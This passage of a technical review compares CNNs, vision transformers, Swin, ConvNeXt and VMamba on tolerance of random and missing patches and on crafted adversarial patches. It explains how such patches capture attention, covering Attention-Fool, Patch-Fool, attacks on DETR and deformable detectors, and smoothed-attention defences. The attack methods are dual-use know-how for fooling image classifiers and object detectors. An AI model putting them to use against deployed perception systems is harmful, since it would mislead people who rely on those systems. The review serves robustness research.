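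| Training method | Random changes | Crafted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Single-step attacks | 88.9 | 0.01 |
| Projected gradient descent | 95.3 | 45.8 |
| MART, a later variant | 94.3 | 51.3 |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 95.5 | 32.5 |

The second network has no resistance to the stronger attack, even though its random score is close to the third network's. The last three networks' random scores are within 1.3 points of each other and rank the networks in the reverse order of their scores on crafted attacks. Zhang and colleagues intended this tradeoff. Their method, in the last row, gives less weight to extreme attacked examples in order to do better on typical ones.

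Worst-case scores are still averages over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a robust accuracy of 90% does not show which images are easiest to attack. An attacker who can choose the image as well as the patch will look for the easiest ones.

### The case for a link

There is a serious argument on the other side. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, hold that errors under random noise and errors under attack are two signs of the same weakness. For a linear classifier, the link is exact. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

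$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. So anyone who sees 1% of errors in noise should expect small adversarial changes to exist.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found that its prediction was close for most images. In one example, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a gradient search found one at 0.189. Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. It implies that if the error rate μ in noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within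 a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error. A network therefore can't be robust to small changes to noisy images unless its error rate in noise is close to zero.

This is consistent with the analysis by Fawzi and colleagues, which rests on the same geometry. The formula shows why a good score in noise offers so little protection. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion, a ten-million-fold improvement, increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60, which is still nine times closer than a typical noisy image. An ordinary random test could not detect an error rate that low.

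Robustness to random noise is linked to robustness to small crafted changes when both can alter the whole image. The link is much weaker for crafted patches. Images that differ from a photograph only inside one 16×16 square are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, and whole-image noise has zero probability of producing one. An error rate measured with such noise therefore doesn't strictly limit what the network does on those images. The nearest image that causes an error may be very close to the photograph but require changes all over the picture, which a patch attacker can't make.

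Distance also matters less to a patch attacker. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker can always move at least 14 units from the original by changing one image patch, and up to 28 if the original is pure black and white. The errors in Ford and colleagues' examples were only a fraction of a unit away. The distance to the nearest error is therefore of little use in predicting whether a patch attack will succeed, because the attacker can move much further but in far fewer dimensions.

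Most natural corruption is not Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and blur, but reduced it from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe contrast corruption and also reduced it under severe fog. They also found that adversarial training made one handwritten-digit network more robust to small crafted changes but no more robust to noise.

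A bad result on random damage is still informative, because the patch attacker may use any colours, so a randomly corrupted image patch that fools the network is itself a successful adversarial patch. Ford and colleagues similarly suggest using noise to screen proposed defences. They tested several published defences that had made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the errors, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

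## How transformers tolerate noisy and missing patches

In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, DeiT-small tolerated random damage better than ResNet50. The gap between the effects of crafted and random changes can't explain this difference, because it exists in both kinds of network. The usual explanation is that attention lets a transformer give damaged patches less weight. Experiments with missing patches partly support this, but some CNNs without attention are almost as tolerant.

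### From a damaged patch to the class token

Suppose noise or black pixels cover half of an image's 196 patches. A vision transformer computes each initial token from a single patch, so the damage affects only 98 tokens, and the other 98 enter the first layer exactly as they would for the clean image.

In the first layer, each intact token draws on all the others through attention. Let β be the total attention weight that it gives to damaged tokens. Its update is then

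$$(1-\beta)\,\bar v_{\text{intact}}+\beta\,\bar v_{\text{damaged}}$$

where each v̄ is the average of the values in that group, weighted by attention. If damaged and intact tokens get equal match scores, β is about 50%. If the damaged tokens score 3 points lower, the softmax cuts β to about 5%. The layer adds this update to the token, which also keeps its own undamaged content. Later layers repeat the process, and the class token gathers its evidence in the same way.

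The design does not guarantee that a damaged token will score low, because the token's key depends on its pixels. If the damaged tokens scored 3 points higher than the intact ones, β would be 95%.

Classification also rarely needs the whole picture. *CODI* (Dai, Xu et al., 2026) reports that the class token in a transformer trained without labels, using the DINOv2 method, gave high attention to only a few patches, such as those showing an animal's eyes or mouth. Random damage is unlikely to hit all of them. If any one of ten such patches were enough for the right answer, randomly removing half the picture would remove all ten less than 0.1% of the time. Removing 80% would do so about 10% of the time.

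### Removing patches from 50,000 images

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, measured how well transformers tolerate missing patches on the full ImageNet validation set. They divided each image into the usual 14×14 grid and set every pixel in some of the squares to zero. In one test, they chose the squares at random and averaged the results of five runs. In two others, they removed the foreground or the background, using the attention maps of DINO, a transformer trained without labels, to locate each.

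DeiT-small still classified about 70% of images correctly when half of their patches were missing at random, compared with about 80% on intact images. ResNet50 scored 0.1% under the same conditions, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The base-sized DeiT was still 37% accurate with 90% of the image missing.

Transformers also did better than ResNet50 when squares were removed only from the foreground or only from the background. In one set of results, the base-sized DeiT's accuracy fell from 81.7% on intact images to 75.5% with half of the squares removed at random. It fell to 68.1% and 71.3% in the foreground and background tests, but the caption is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which test. Half of the foreground, as measured by DINO's attention, can be as little as a tenth of the pixels, so the position of the damage matters as well as its area.

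Naseer and colleagues then compared the features each network uses to compute its class scores for intact images and for the same images with squares missing. In a transformer, these features are the class token after the last layer. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of features.

| Share of squares removed | ResNet50 | DeiT, base-sized |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.77 |
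| 75% | 0.07 | 0.56 |

The class token changes when half of the picture is missing, but it still resembles the original. ResNet50's features have little in common with the original ones even when only a quarter of the picture is missing.

Naseer and colleagues blacked out the same squares in every validation image and averaged the base-sized DeiT's attention at each layer. The first layers spread attention over all areas, including the black ones, and deeper layers concentrated it on the squares that were still visible. Damaged tokens therefore contribute early on and lose influence later. The maps don't prove that this shift in attention preserves the model's answer.

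Another possible explanation is that the position vectors help the network reconstruct what is missing. To test this, Naseer and colleagues shuffled the image patches. DeiT kept more of its accuracy than the CNNs did, and a version without position vectors tolerated shuffling even better. They concluded that the position vectors don't explain the tolerance, although shuffling tests that explanation only indirectly.

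### What black squares do to a CNN

In a CNN, damage spreads from missing patches into intact ones. ResNet50 begins with a 7×7 filter and a pooling step that reduce the image to a 56×56 grid, on which a 16×16 patch occupies 16 positions. If an intact patch is surrounded by black ones, black pixels have already influenced 15 of its 16 positions, and the next 3×3 filter carries their influence to the last one. When half of the patches are blacked out at random, about 94% of the intact ones in the interior of the image have a black patch on at least one side, so this happens to some extent almost everywhere.

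Naseer and colleagues also set a random quarter of ResNet50's internal values to zero at different depths. Its accuracy was 0.14% when they did this before the first of the network's four main stages, 74% before the fourth, and 76% just before the final averaging step. Missing values therefore reduce accuracy most when many layers of filters still have to process them.

The edges of the black squares also resemble real objects. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares in 10,000 ImageNet pictures and found that ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", an effect they call missingness bias. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the network's new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the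 least relevant squares first, which suggests that the black squares did more harm than the loss of what they covered. Grey, coloured and randomly speckled squares had similar effects, while blurred squares caused less bias.

Edges aren't the only problem. Naseer and colleagues shrank each picture to 128×128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224×224 image. The object was complete and the picture had only two artificial edges, yet ResNet50's average accuracy was 5.4%, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-small. ResNet50 may do badly because it gives all 49 final positions equal weight, and most of them lie over black. But Swin also averages its final tokens, and Naseer and colleagues found that it tolerates missing patches well, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

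Some certified defences remove missing squares more cleanly by deleting their tokens. Transformers allow this because the remaining tokens keep their position vectors and attention works with any number of tokens. In the formula above, deletion makes β exactly zero, whereas a black square still produces a token that receives attention and contributes a value.

Jain and colleagues tried both methods on a small ViT. Black squares biased it much less than they biased ResNet-50, and deleting the tokens reduced the bias further. Attention therefore suppresses black tokens only partly. Both networks had trained with the same simple augmentation, random crops and horizontal flips, so heavier augmentation can't explain the transformer's lower bias.

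Training can still make a CNN much less sensitive to missing patches. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out at random, it kept its original predictions far more often as squares were removed. Retraining the ViT with half of its tokens deleted made little difference. Much of ResNet-50's sensitivity therefore came from the lack of blacked-out squares in its original training data.

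### How much of the credit belongs to attention

Naseer and colleagues compared DeiT with a ResNet50 that differed in training as well as architecture. The ResNet50 had none of DeiT's heavy augmentation, some of which overwrites parts of the training images. Differences in training mattered a great deal in Bai and colleagues' experiments. ConvNeXt, the CNN modelled on Swin, is a fairer comparison.

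In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022), Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues repeated the random removal test on five pairs of ConvNeXt and Swin networks of nearly equal size and accuracy. Four older CNNs had lost half of their accuracy with about 10% of the squares missing and nearly all of it with 40% missing. ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy even with more than 50% missing. Swin was slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt when less than half of the picture was missing, and clearly more accurate when more than half was. The steep loss of accuracy is therefore a feature of older CNNs and their training, not of convolution itself.

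To test more realistic obstacles than black squares, Ruiz and colleagues also placed 92 simulated objects in a kitchen and slid a bookend, a die or a green block between each object and the camera. They counted how often a network that had recognised the unobstructed object still had the right class among its top five guesses. This rate fell steeply for both Swin and ConvNeXt networks as the obstacle approached the centre. At the worst point every Swin network did better than its ConvNeXt counterpart, and elsewhere the two performed similarly.

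Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, extended the comparison to VMamba, which uses no attention. It is a state-space model: it scans the image patches in sequence, carrying information along in an internal state, and the patches themselves affect how it updates that state. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on 5,000 ImageNet images that the networks classified almost perfectly when intact, so the figures aren't comparable with those of Naseer and colleagues. (The original table has ten rows for nine levels of damage, and the first row evidently shows intact images.)

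| Network | Intact | 50% removed, 16-pixel squares | 90% removed, 16-pixel squares | 50% removed, 8-pixel squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 97.2 | 70.1 | 16.7 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt, base | 97.8 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 58.1 |
| ViT, small | 96.1 | 85.1 | 15.9 | 25.9 |
| ViT, base | 97.5 | 89.2 | 19.7 | 40.0 |
| VMamba, base | 98.0 | 90.9 | 41.6 | 58.3 |
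| Swin, tiny | 97.2 | 91.1 | 47.2 | 85.4 |
| Swin, base | 97.6 | 93.3 | 53.5 | 88.4 |

When half of the image is missing in 16-pixel squares, the base-sized ConvNeXt and ViT score about the same, and VMamba scores slightly higher than both. This kind of tolerance therefore does not require global attention. ConvNeXt also gains 19 points from its tiny to its base size, far more than the 4.5-point gap between the base-sized ConvNeXt and Swin. But Swin scores highest in every column for damaged images, and its lead over ConvNeXt grows as the damage gets worse.

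The base-sized version of MambaVision, which combines state-space layers with attention, kept 78.9% accuracy with half of the picture missing, 10 points less than ConvNeXt. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that models tolerate missing patches because their mixing of patches depends on the image, as it does in attention and in VMamba.

### Teaching a CNN to ignore patches

Black squares contain no information about other objects. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) made the task harder by filling the missing squares with pieces of other photographs. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell much further than Swin's, and the gap widened as they replaced more squares.

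Lee and colleagues then used the same operation in training. If 30% of a training image came from another picture, the network had to assign 30% of the label to that picture's class. ConvNeXt trained this way matched an ordinary Swin on images with replaced squares, while Swin gained little from the training. They conclude that the training gives CNNs an ability that transformers already have.

The benefit was smaller for obstacles with natural shapes. On ImageNet pictures with drones, popcorn and other cut-out objects pasted over 10% to 30% of the image, the training raised the tiny ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.6% to 48.9%, still well below Swin's 56.5%. The gap was larger for the small versions, with ConvNeXt at 50.1% and Swin at 60.4%. Training on square pieces thus gives ConvNeXt only part of Swin's tolerance of obstacles.

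Neither Swin nor ConvNeXt did consistently better on photographs of real objects behind painted blocks. Without the special training, Swin led by 1.5 points at the tiny size and ConvNeXt led by 4.1 points at the small size. The collection has only about 40 objects, with 12 obstructed photographs of each, so gaps this small may well be due to chance.

Attention also doesn't make a transformer ignore irrelevant content in general. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, swapped the backgrounds of photographs rather than removing patches. Replacing a background from the same class with one from a random class lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for the base-sized ConvNeXt, 4.3 for ViT and 4.5 for Swin. They also trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label.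 Nearly all the networks, with or without attention, relied on the digit and ignored the photograph. Across these and other tests, including confidence estimates and unfamiliar kinds of images, they found that neither transformers nor convolutional networks were clearly better.

The evidence on noise is similar. ImageNet-C results are usually given as mean corruption error, scaled so that AlexNet, an early CNN, scores 100. Naseer and colleagues report 76.7 for ResNet50 and 54.6 for DeiT-small. But *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.5 for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 53.6 for the base-sized ConvNeXt. The newer recipe closes nearly half of the gap between ResNet50 and DeiT-small, and the newer CNN closes the rest, although it is about four times as large as DeiT-small. ImageNet-C corrupts the whole image, so there are no clean patches for attention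 to favour.

### Damage that cuts across the grid

The last column of the table by Malik and colleagues shows a limit to this tolerance. Shrinking the missing squares from 16 pixels to 8, with half of the picture still missing, cuts the base-sized ViT's accuracy from 89.2% to 40.0%. Each image patch now contains four squares, and the chance that all four survive is one in 16. On average, about 12 of the 196 tokens are fully intact and about 12 are fully black. The rest mix real content with black. Attention can give such a token less weight, but it can't separate the real content from the black.

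Swin loses only about 5 points from the same change. Its image patches start at 4×4 pixels, so each one is still either intact or black. ConvNeXt's first filters also cover separate 4×4 blocks, yet its base-sized version loses 31 points. This is some evidence that Swin's attention contributes to its tolerance.

Naseer and colleagues checked for this grid effect by shifting their 16-pixel squares so that none lined up with the transformer's image patches. The transformers still did better than ResNet50, but the large ViT, which had trained without DeiT's heavy augmentation, lost much more accuracy than with aligned squares. Tests that remove whole grid cells therefore tend to overstate a transformer's robustness to real obstacles, which rarely follow its grid.

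Malik and colleagues found a similar weakness when they removed a growing share of the pixels in each successive image patch, leaving most patches partly damaged. ConvNeXt and VMamba were more robust to this damage than ViT and Swin. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and their captions, are also vulnerable to scattered obstacles. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), grid-like and rain-like obstacles began to blur the distinction between vehicle and background at 20% coverage.

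### Differences among newer encoders

Many current vision systems use a large pre-trained transformer as an encoder, which turns an image into features for other tasks. These encoders can differ in how well they tolerate noisy or missing patches, even when they all use attention. In the CLIP study, two models had the same architecture and input size, but the one with stronger augmentation and better training data was more robust to obstacles.

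*PoseBench* (2026) tested how well the features of ten encoder families capture an object's pose, and grouped the photographs by how much of the object was visible. When less than a quarter was visible, DINOv2's score fell the least. The scores of BEiT, which learns by predicting hidden parts of images, and a ViT trained on labels fell the most. DeiT III's score hardly changed, but only because it was low even for fully visible objects. The newer DINOv3 scored lower than DINOv2 on real photographs overall (0.692 against 0.736, where 1 is perfect).

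Tolerance also depends on the task. Dai and colleagues found that when a DINOv2 model performed segmentation, which means labelling every part of an image, it made most of its errors at patches that received little attention from the class token. An encoder can classify an image correctly from a few informative patches, but segmentation needs a reliable token for every patch.

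## How a crafted patch captures attention

A transformer can ignore a damaged token only if the token's key scores low, and an attacker can choose pixels whose key scores high. Lovisotto et al. and Gu et al. both proposed, at about the same time, that this is why crafted patches do so much harm to vision transformers. Their experiments support much of the claim, but a patch can also do harm through the content it passes on, without drawing extra attention.

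### Two routes out of one token

Suppose the attacker controls a single image patch, whose token is number k. In the first layer all the other tokens are still clean, so the patch can affect them in only two ways: through its value and through its key. Let w be the attention weights that some other token uses for its update and v the values, with a prime for the quantities under attack. The update then changes by

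$$w_k\,(v'_k-v_k)+\sum_j (w'_j-w_j)\,v'_j$$

The first term is the value route, where the patch passes on different content with its attention weight unchanged. The second term is the attention route, where the patch's new key changes the attention weight on every token.

If all 197 match scores are equal, token k has a weight of about 0.5%, so the value route carries very little. If the attacker raises token k's score by s above the others, its weight becomes

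$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+196}$$

This reaches one half at s = 5.3 and 99% at s = 9.9. (These are scores after the division by √d. In the base-sized model, the dot product itself has to rise by about 42 and 79.)

The patch's attention weight and the strength of its value multiply each other's effect. As a simplified example, suppose each clean value adds one point to the correct class's lead and the patch's value subtracts m points. If the patch receives a fraction w of the attention, the lead is (1−w) − wm, which turns negative once m exceeds (1−w)/w. That threshold is 196 when all 197 tokens receive equal attention, 1 when the patch receives half of the attention, and about 0.01 when it receives 99%.

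A weaker patch can succeed in a real network than the toy case suggests, because many clean tokens contribute little to the correct class and the patch can draw attention in every head and layer. The class token is especially vulnerable because it receives all its evidence through attention. A patch that dominates the class token's attention adds false evidence and blocks the true evidence.

### Why one key can draw every query

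To capture a layer, the patch's key has to match nearly all the queries at once, which is possible only if the queries point in roughly the same direction. Lovisotto and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of trained networks and found that they often form two separate clusters. A successful patch moves its key out of the key cluster and towards the queries. Because the clusters are separate, all the queries lie in about the same direction from the key, so it gets closer to all of them together. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving towards some queries would mean moving away from others.

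To find out what makes attention easy to capture, they built an artificial attention layer. Its tokens were random vectors of length d whose entries had mean μ and variance 1. Each token's query was −w times the token and its key was w times the token, where w is a fixed scale. The attacker could change each entry of one token by at most ε, and had to make at least 95% of the queries assign that token an attention weight of 0.99 or more. The ε needed for this fell as w, d or the magnitude of μ increased.

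A short calculation shows why. With μ positive, the attacker lowers every entry of the token by ε. The token's score with another token's query then changes by

$$w^2\varepsilon\,(\mu\sqrt{d}+z)$$

where z is random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and differs from query to query. If μ is zero, only z remains, so the score rises for half of the queries and falls for the other half. If μ is 1 and d is 64, μ√d is 8, and the score rises for practically every query. With w and ε also equal to 1, the average rise is 8 points, which would turn equal scores into a weight of 94%.

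Trained transformers meet all three conditions to some extent. Their queries and keys have many dimensions. Their tokens are usually not centred on zero, because the normalisation step before attention adds learned offsets. Training also enlarges the projections. The combined query and key matrix in the first layer can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61 in the base-sized ViT and 175 in the base-sized DeiT, compared with 0.8 before training. These stretch factors don't predict how vulnerable a particular network is to attack. DeiT's are larger than ViT's in each of the first six layers, but DeiT was more robust.

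### What an ordinary attack overlooks

The usual patch attack follows the gradient of the classification loss. At each attention layer this gradient has two parts, one from changes in the values with the attention weights held fixed and one from changes in the weights. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the second part to the first in ViT, DeiT and a detector, and found that the second was typically about 20 times smaller. The usual attack therefore optimizes the patch almost as if the attention weights were constant. The gap narrows in the last layers, where the median ratio reached 0.47 for the small ViT, but the gradient still has to pass back through all the earlier layers to reach the pixels.

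They attribute the imbalance to the softmax, which is nearly flat when one token has almost all the weight or almost none. Raising the patch's score from 0 to 1 above the other tokens' scores increases its weight only from 0.5% to 1.4%, whereas going from 5 to 6 increases it from 43% to 67%. A search that uses only the local slope therefore gets little indication of the large gain at higher scores.

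The Attention-Fool attack adds a second term to the loss, based on the match scores between the queries and the patch's key before the softmax. Raising a score by a given amount changes this term equally whether the score is low or high, so the optimization signal does not fade. The attack rescales queries and keys to make different heads comparable, and combines the heads and layers so that capturing a lot of attention in a few of them counts for more than capturing a little in many. One version uses all the queries, and another uses only the class token's.

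### Results on classifiers

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with one aligned 16×16 patch in the top-left corner, using 250 steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. "Momentum" means that each step follows a running average of recent gradients. The attack in the last column adds the attention term for the class token.

| Network | Clean | Ordinary loss | With momentum | With momentum and attention term |
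|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT, tiny | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT, base | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT, base, 384-pixel input | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT, tiny | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT, base | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT, base, 384-pixel input | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

Under the strongest attack, accuracy fell to 0.1% for the base-sized ViT and 13.1% for the base-sized DeiT, compared with 49.0% for ResNet50. The patch covered only 0.17% of the image for the two networks with larger inputs, but accuracy fell to 1.9% for the ViT in this pair.

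Much of this damage was possible without the attention term. Momentum alone took the base-sized DeiT from 36.0% to 16.8%, and adding the attention term lowered it by less than 4 points more. For the base-sized ViT, the attention term alone gave 2.6%, about the same as momentum alone. So a better general-purpose search can fix part of the ordinary search's weakness.

Part of ResNet50's lead also depends on the patch being in the corner of the image. With the patch in the centre, ResNet50's robust accuracy dropped to 31.1%, while the base-sized ViT and DeiT stayed at 0.2% and 11.7%, so the gap between ResNet50 and DeiT shrank from 36 points to 19. The comparison also used off-the-shelf networks, without the matched training in Gu and colleagues' study.

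Smaller patches did less harm. Against an 8×8-pixel patch, which covers a quarter of one cell, the base-sized ViT kept 50.1% accuracy and DeiT kept 65.3%. Even with a full-sized patch, a random-search attack that used no gradients left the two networks at 49.8% and 57.3%.

The attention term helped much less when the patch had to produce one particular wrong class. It raised the success rate from 75.2% to 77.1% for the base-sized DeiT and from 42.7% to 43.6% for the base-sized ViT, but lowered it slightly for the tiny DeiT. Lovisotto and colleagues, who tried only one target class, suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two parts of the loss. It may also be that capturing attention mainly suppresses evidence for the true class, and the patch still needs the right values to supply evidence for a chosen class.

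High attention scores somewhere in the network are evidently not enough to cause an error, and an attention term can even weaken the attack. Applied only to the second layer of the base-sized ViT, the term left 39.1% accuracy, compared with 3.1% without any such term, although applying it only to the first layer left 0.0%. Without the rescaling of queries and keys, the attack on all queries left 81.6%, close to clean accuracy. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in *Patch-Fool*, where simply adding a term based on the weights after the softmax raised the base-sized DeiT's robust accuracy from 22% to 63%.

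### An object detector that stops finding objects

The clearest evidence that a patch can work by capturing attention comes from DETR, a model that finds and labels every object in a picture. DETR runs the picture through a CNN and passes the grid of features to a transformer as tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch near the top-left corner of 100 pictures from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, and tried to make DETR miss the objects elsewhere. Their attention term targeted one token in the first transformer layer.

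The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the model finds the objects, labels them correctly and draws tight boxes around them. The patch measured 64×64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the picture. The four columns are versions of DETR with different CNNs, and the "fine" versions use a grid with twice the resolution.

| Attack | ResNet50 | ResNet50, fine | ResNet101 | ResNet101, fine |
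|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary loss | 34.9 | 17.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Ordinary loss and attention term | 21.0 | 7.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Attention term alone | 29.5 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 10.2 |

The search in the last row did not use DETR's output. It only raised the scores of one token, but did more harm than the ordinary attack in every column. With a smaller patch of 48×48 pixels, this remained true for the ResNet101 versions but not for the ResNet50 ones. The evaluation excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the missing objects were elsewhere in the picture.

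Lovisotto and colleagues then replaced the attacked token with the same token from the clean picture. This brought the scores back to between 49 and 57 after the attacks with the attention term, but they stayed between 18 and 39 after the ordinary attack, so its damage had spread over several tokens. The swap shows that Attention-Fool works through a single token, but it doesn't distinguish between the two routes because the replaced token supplies both a key and a value.

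*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacks DETR's attention without a patch. The attack changes every pixel of the image by at most 8/255 and targets only the transformer's match scores at the tokens where DETR had found objects. On the 5,000 COCO validation images, it reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, while random noise within the same limit reduced it only to 39.9. Targeting the weights after the softmax, instead of the scores before it, was much less effective and left mAP at 7.96. This agrees with Lovisotto and colleagues' account of the gradient.

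The most effective target in that study made all the scores equal, so attention spread evenly over the picture rather than being captured by one token. Reversing the order of the scores or shuffling them also reduced the detector to less than 3 mAP. A detector can therefore fail whenever its attention goes to the wrong places, even if it isn't concentrated on one token. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself, but their changes to the image pass through the CNN first and alter the values along with the scores, so corrupted values may account for some of the drop in mAP.

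### What changes inside DeiT

Gu and colleagues used an ordinary attack, then computed how strongly the class score depended on each pixel of the attacked image (the gradient) and how much of that total fell inside the patch. A 16×16 patch accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient on DeiT-small, about four times its share of the image area, and 0.42% on ResNet50. The most influential pixel lay inside the patch 8.3% of the time on DeiT-small and 0.17% on ResNet50.

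The patch has disproportionate influence on the transformer, but 98% of the gradient is still outside it. Gu and colleagues note that DeiT's main focus stays on the object and only part of it moves to the patch. Gradients also combine sensitivity through both routes, so the patch's larger share doesn't have to come from attention.

They therefore also used attention rollout, a method that combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the class token. In their example images, crafted patches drew attention, while naturally corrupted patches on the main object received less than before. Rollout doesn't apply to ResNet, so there they mapped the average strength of its internal responses, which hardly changed under either kind of damage. (A patch can divert attention in a robot-control model as well: in *DRIFT* (2026), an area with 3.5%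 of the image tokens took 28% to 33% of the attention from the word for the object to be grasped.)

Attention also lets any image patch reach any other in one step, so the position of a crafted patch should matter little to a transformer. Gu and colleagues found that DeiT's fooling rate was similar across the whole grid, whereas ResNet's was highest in the centre. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet with objects in the corners and on DeiT with objects exactly in the centre. Both patterns persisted. They attribute ResNet's pattern to the fact that a central pixel feeds into more of its later responses than a corner pixel does. Lovisotto and colleagues likewise found that moving the patch to the centre hurt only ResNet50 appreciably.

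Another test moved a finished patch to a new position without optimising it again. The table shows the fooling rate in per cent.

| Network | Original position | 1 pixel sideways | 16 pixels (one cell) | 32 pixels (two cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 0.27 | 8.43 | 4.26 |
| ResNet18 | 39.4 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 2.54 | 29.15 | 18.19 |

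When the patch moves by one cell, the projection matrix multiplies all 768 numbers by the same weights as before, so only the token's position vector changes. When the patch moves by one pixel, the matrix multiplies nearly every number by different weights, and the token changes completely. Gu and colleagues describe the patches as still "highly effective" after a move of a whole cell. That is fair for DeiT-tiny, which keeps almost half of its original fooling rate, but DeiT-small keeps only about a seventh. Alignment with the grid had a stronger effect with patches of 112×112 pixels, for which DeiT-small's fooling rate was 34.5% after a move of one cell and 5.25% after a move of four pixels.

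Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the moved patch still draws attention. It probably does, but identical tokens also have identical values, so the value route would produce the same pattern.

### Transformers with local attention and networks without any

If global attention is the weak point, networks that restrict it or do without it should resist crafted patches better. In Gu and colleagues' single-patch attacks, Swin resisted about as well as the CNNs. LeViT, a hybrid that applies convolutions and then attention, fell between the CNNs and the transformers in robustness. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into the same patches as ViT but mixes them with weights that stay fixed after training. The base-sized Mixer had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet50's and about half of DeiT-small's.

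The Mixer result is the paper's best evidence that attention makes DeiT vulnerable to crafted patches, because Mixer also divides images into patches but doesn't use attention. An attacker can change what a patch contributes to Mixer but not how much weight the mixing gives it. Still, Mixer and DeiT differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that attention alone produces the whole 30-point gap.

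For Swin, Gu and colleagues suggest that one patch can't manipulate attention that stays within small windows and changes partners from layer to layer. In the first layer a captured window has only 49 of the 3,136 tokens. (Capturing it takes less, since 3.9 points of score are enough for half of the attention among 49 tokens.)

Limiting how many positions each query can read does not protect against an attack designed for that limit. Deformable attention, which many newer detectors use, lets each query read only a few positions, for example four, which the network predicts from the query itself. No single key can then draw every query, so attacks like Attention-Fool fail. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, attacked the predicted positions instead. One version needs two patches,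 the first to redirect the positions towards the second, and the second to carry the content that misleads the detector. They report that patches covering less than 1% of the image reduced average precision on COCO to zero.

### Smoothing the attention

If a patch does harm by taking nearly all the attention, a cap on its share should help. Gu and colleagues propose "smoothed attention", which divides every match score Z by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

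$$\frac{e^{Z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_{ij}/T}}$$

A patch whose score is 9.9 above the rest gets 99% of the attention at temperature T = 1. At T = 2, its advantage shrinks to 4.95 and its share of the attention falls to about 42%. A patch with half of the attention at T = 1 gets less than 7% at T = 2. To get back to 99%, the attacker has to raise the patch's score to 19.8 above the rest. That may be impossible, because the normalisation before each attention layer limits how large a key can become.

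In Gu and colleagues' tests, this made DeiT and LeViT more robust at various temperatures and seldom reduced clean accuracy, but it barely helped Swin. They regard the improvement as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability. A harder test would use an attacker who knows the temperature and directly targets the scores, as Attention-Fool does.

They also give a mathematical reason, which is that the updated token deviates less from its clean version under smoothed attention than under ordinary attention. They don't prove this inequality, and it doesn't hold in general. If an attack leaves the attention weights unchanged, their formula gives zero deviation under ordinary attention, but smoothing moves the weights away from their clean values and so creates a deviation. The inequality is plausible when the patch has captured most of the attention, which is the case they had in mind.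 The formula also uses the same token contents for the clean and attacked images, so it leaves out the value route.

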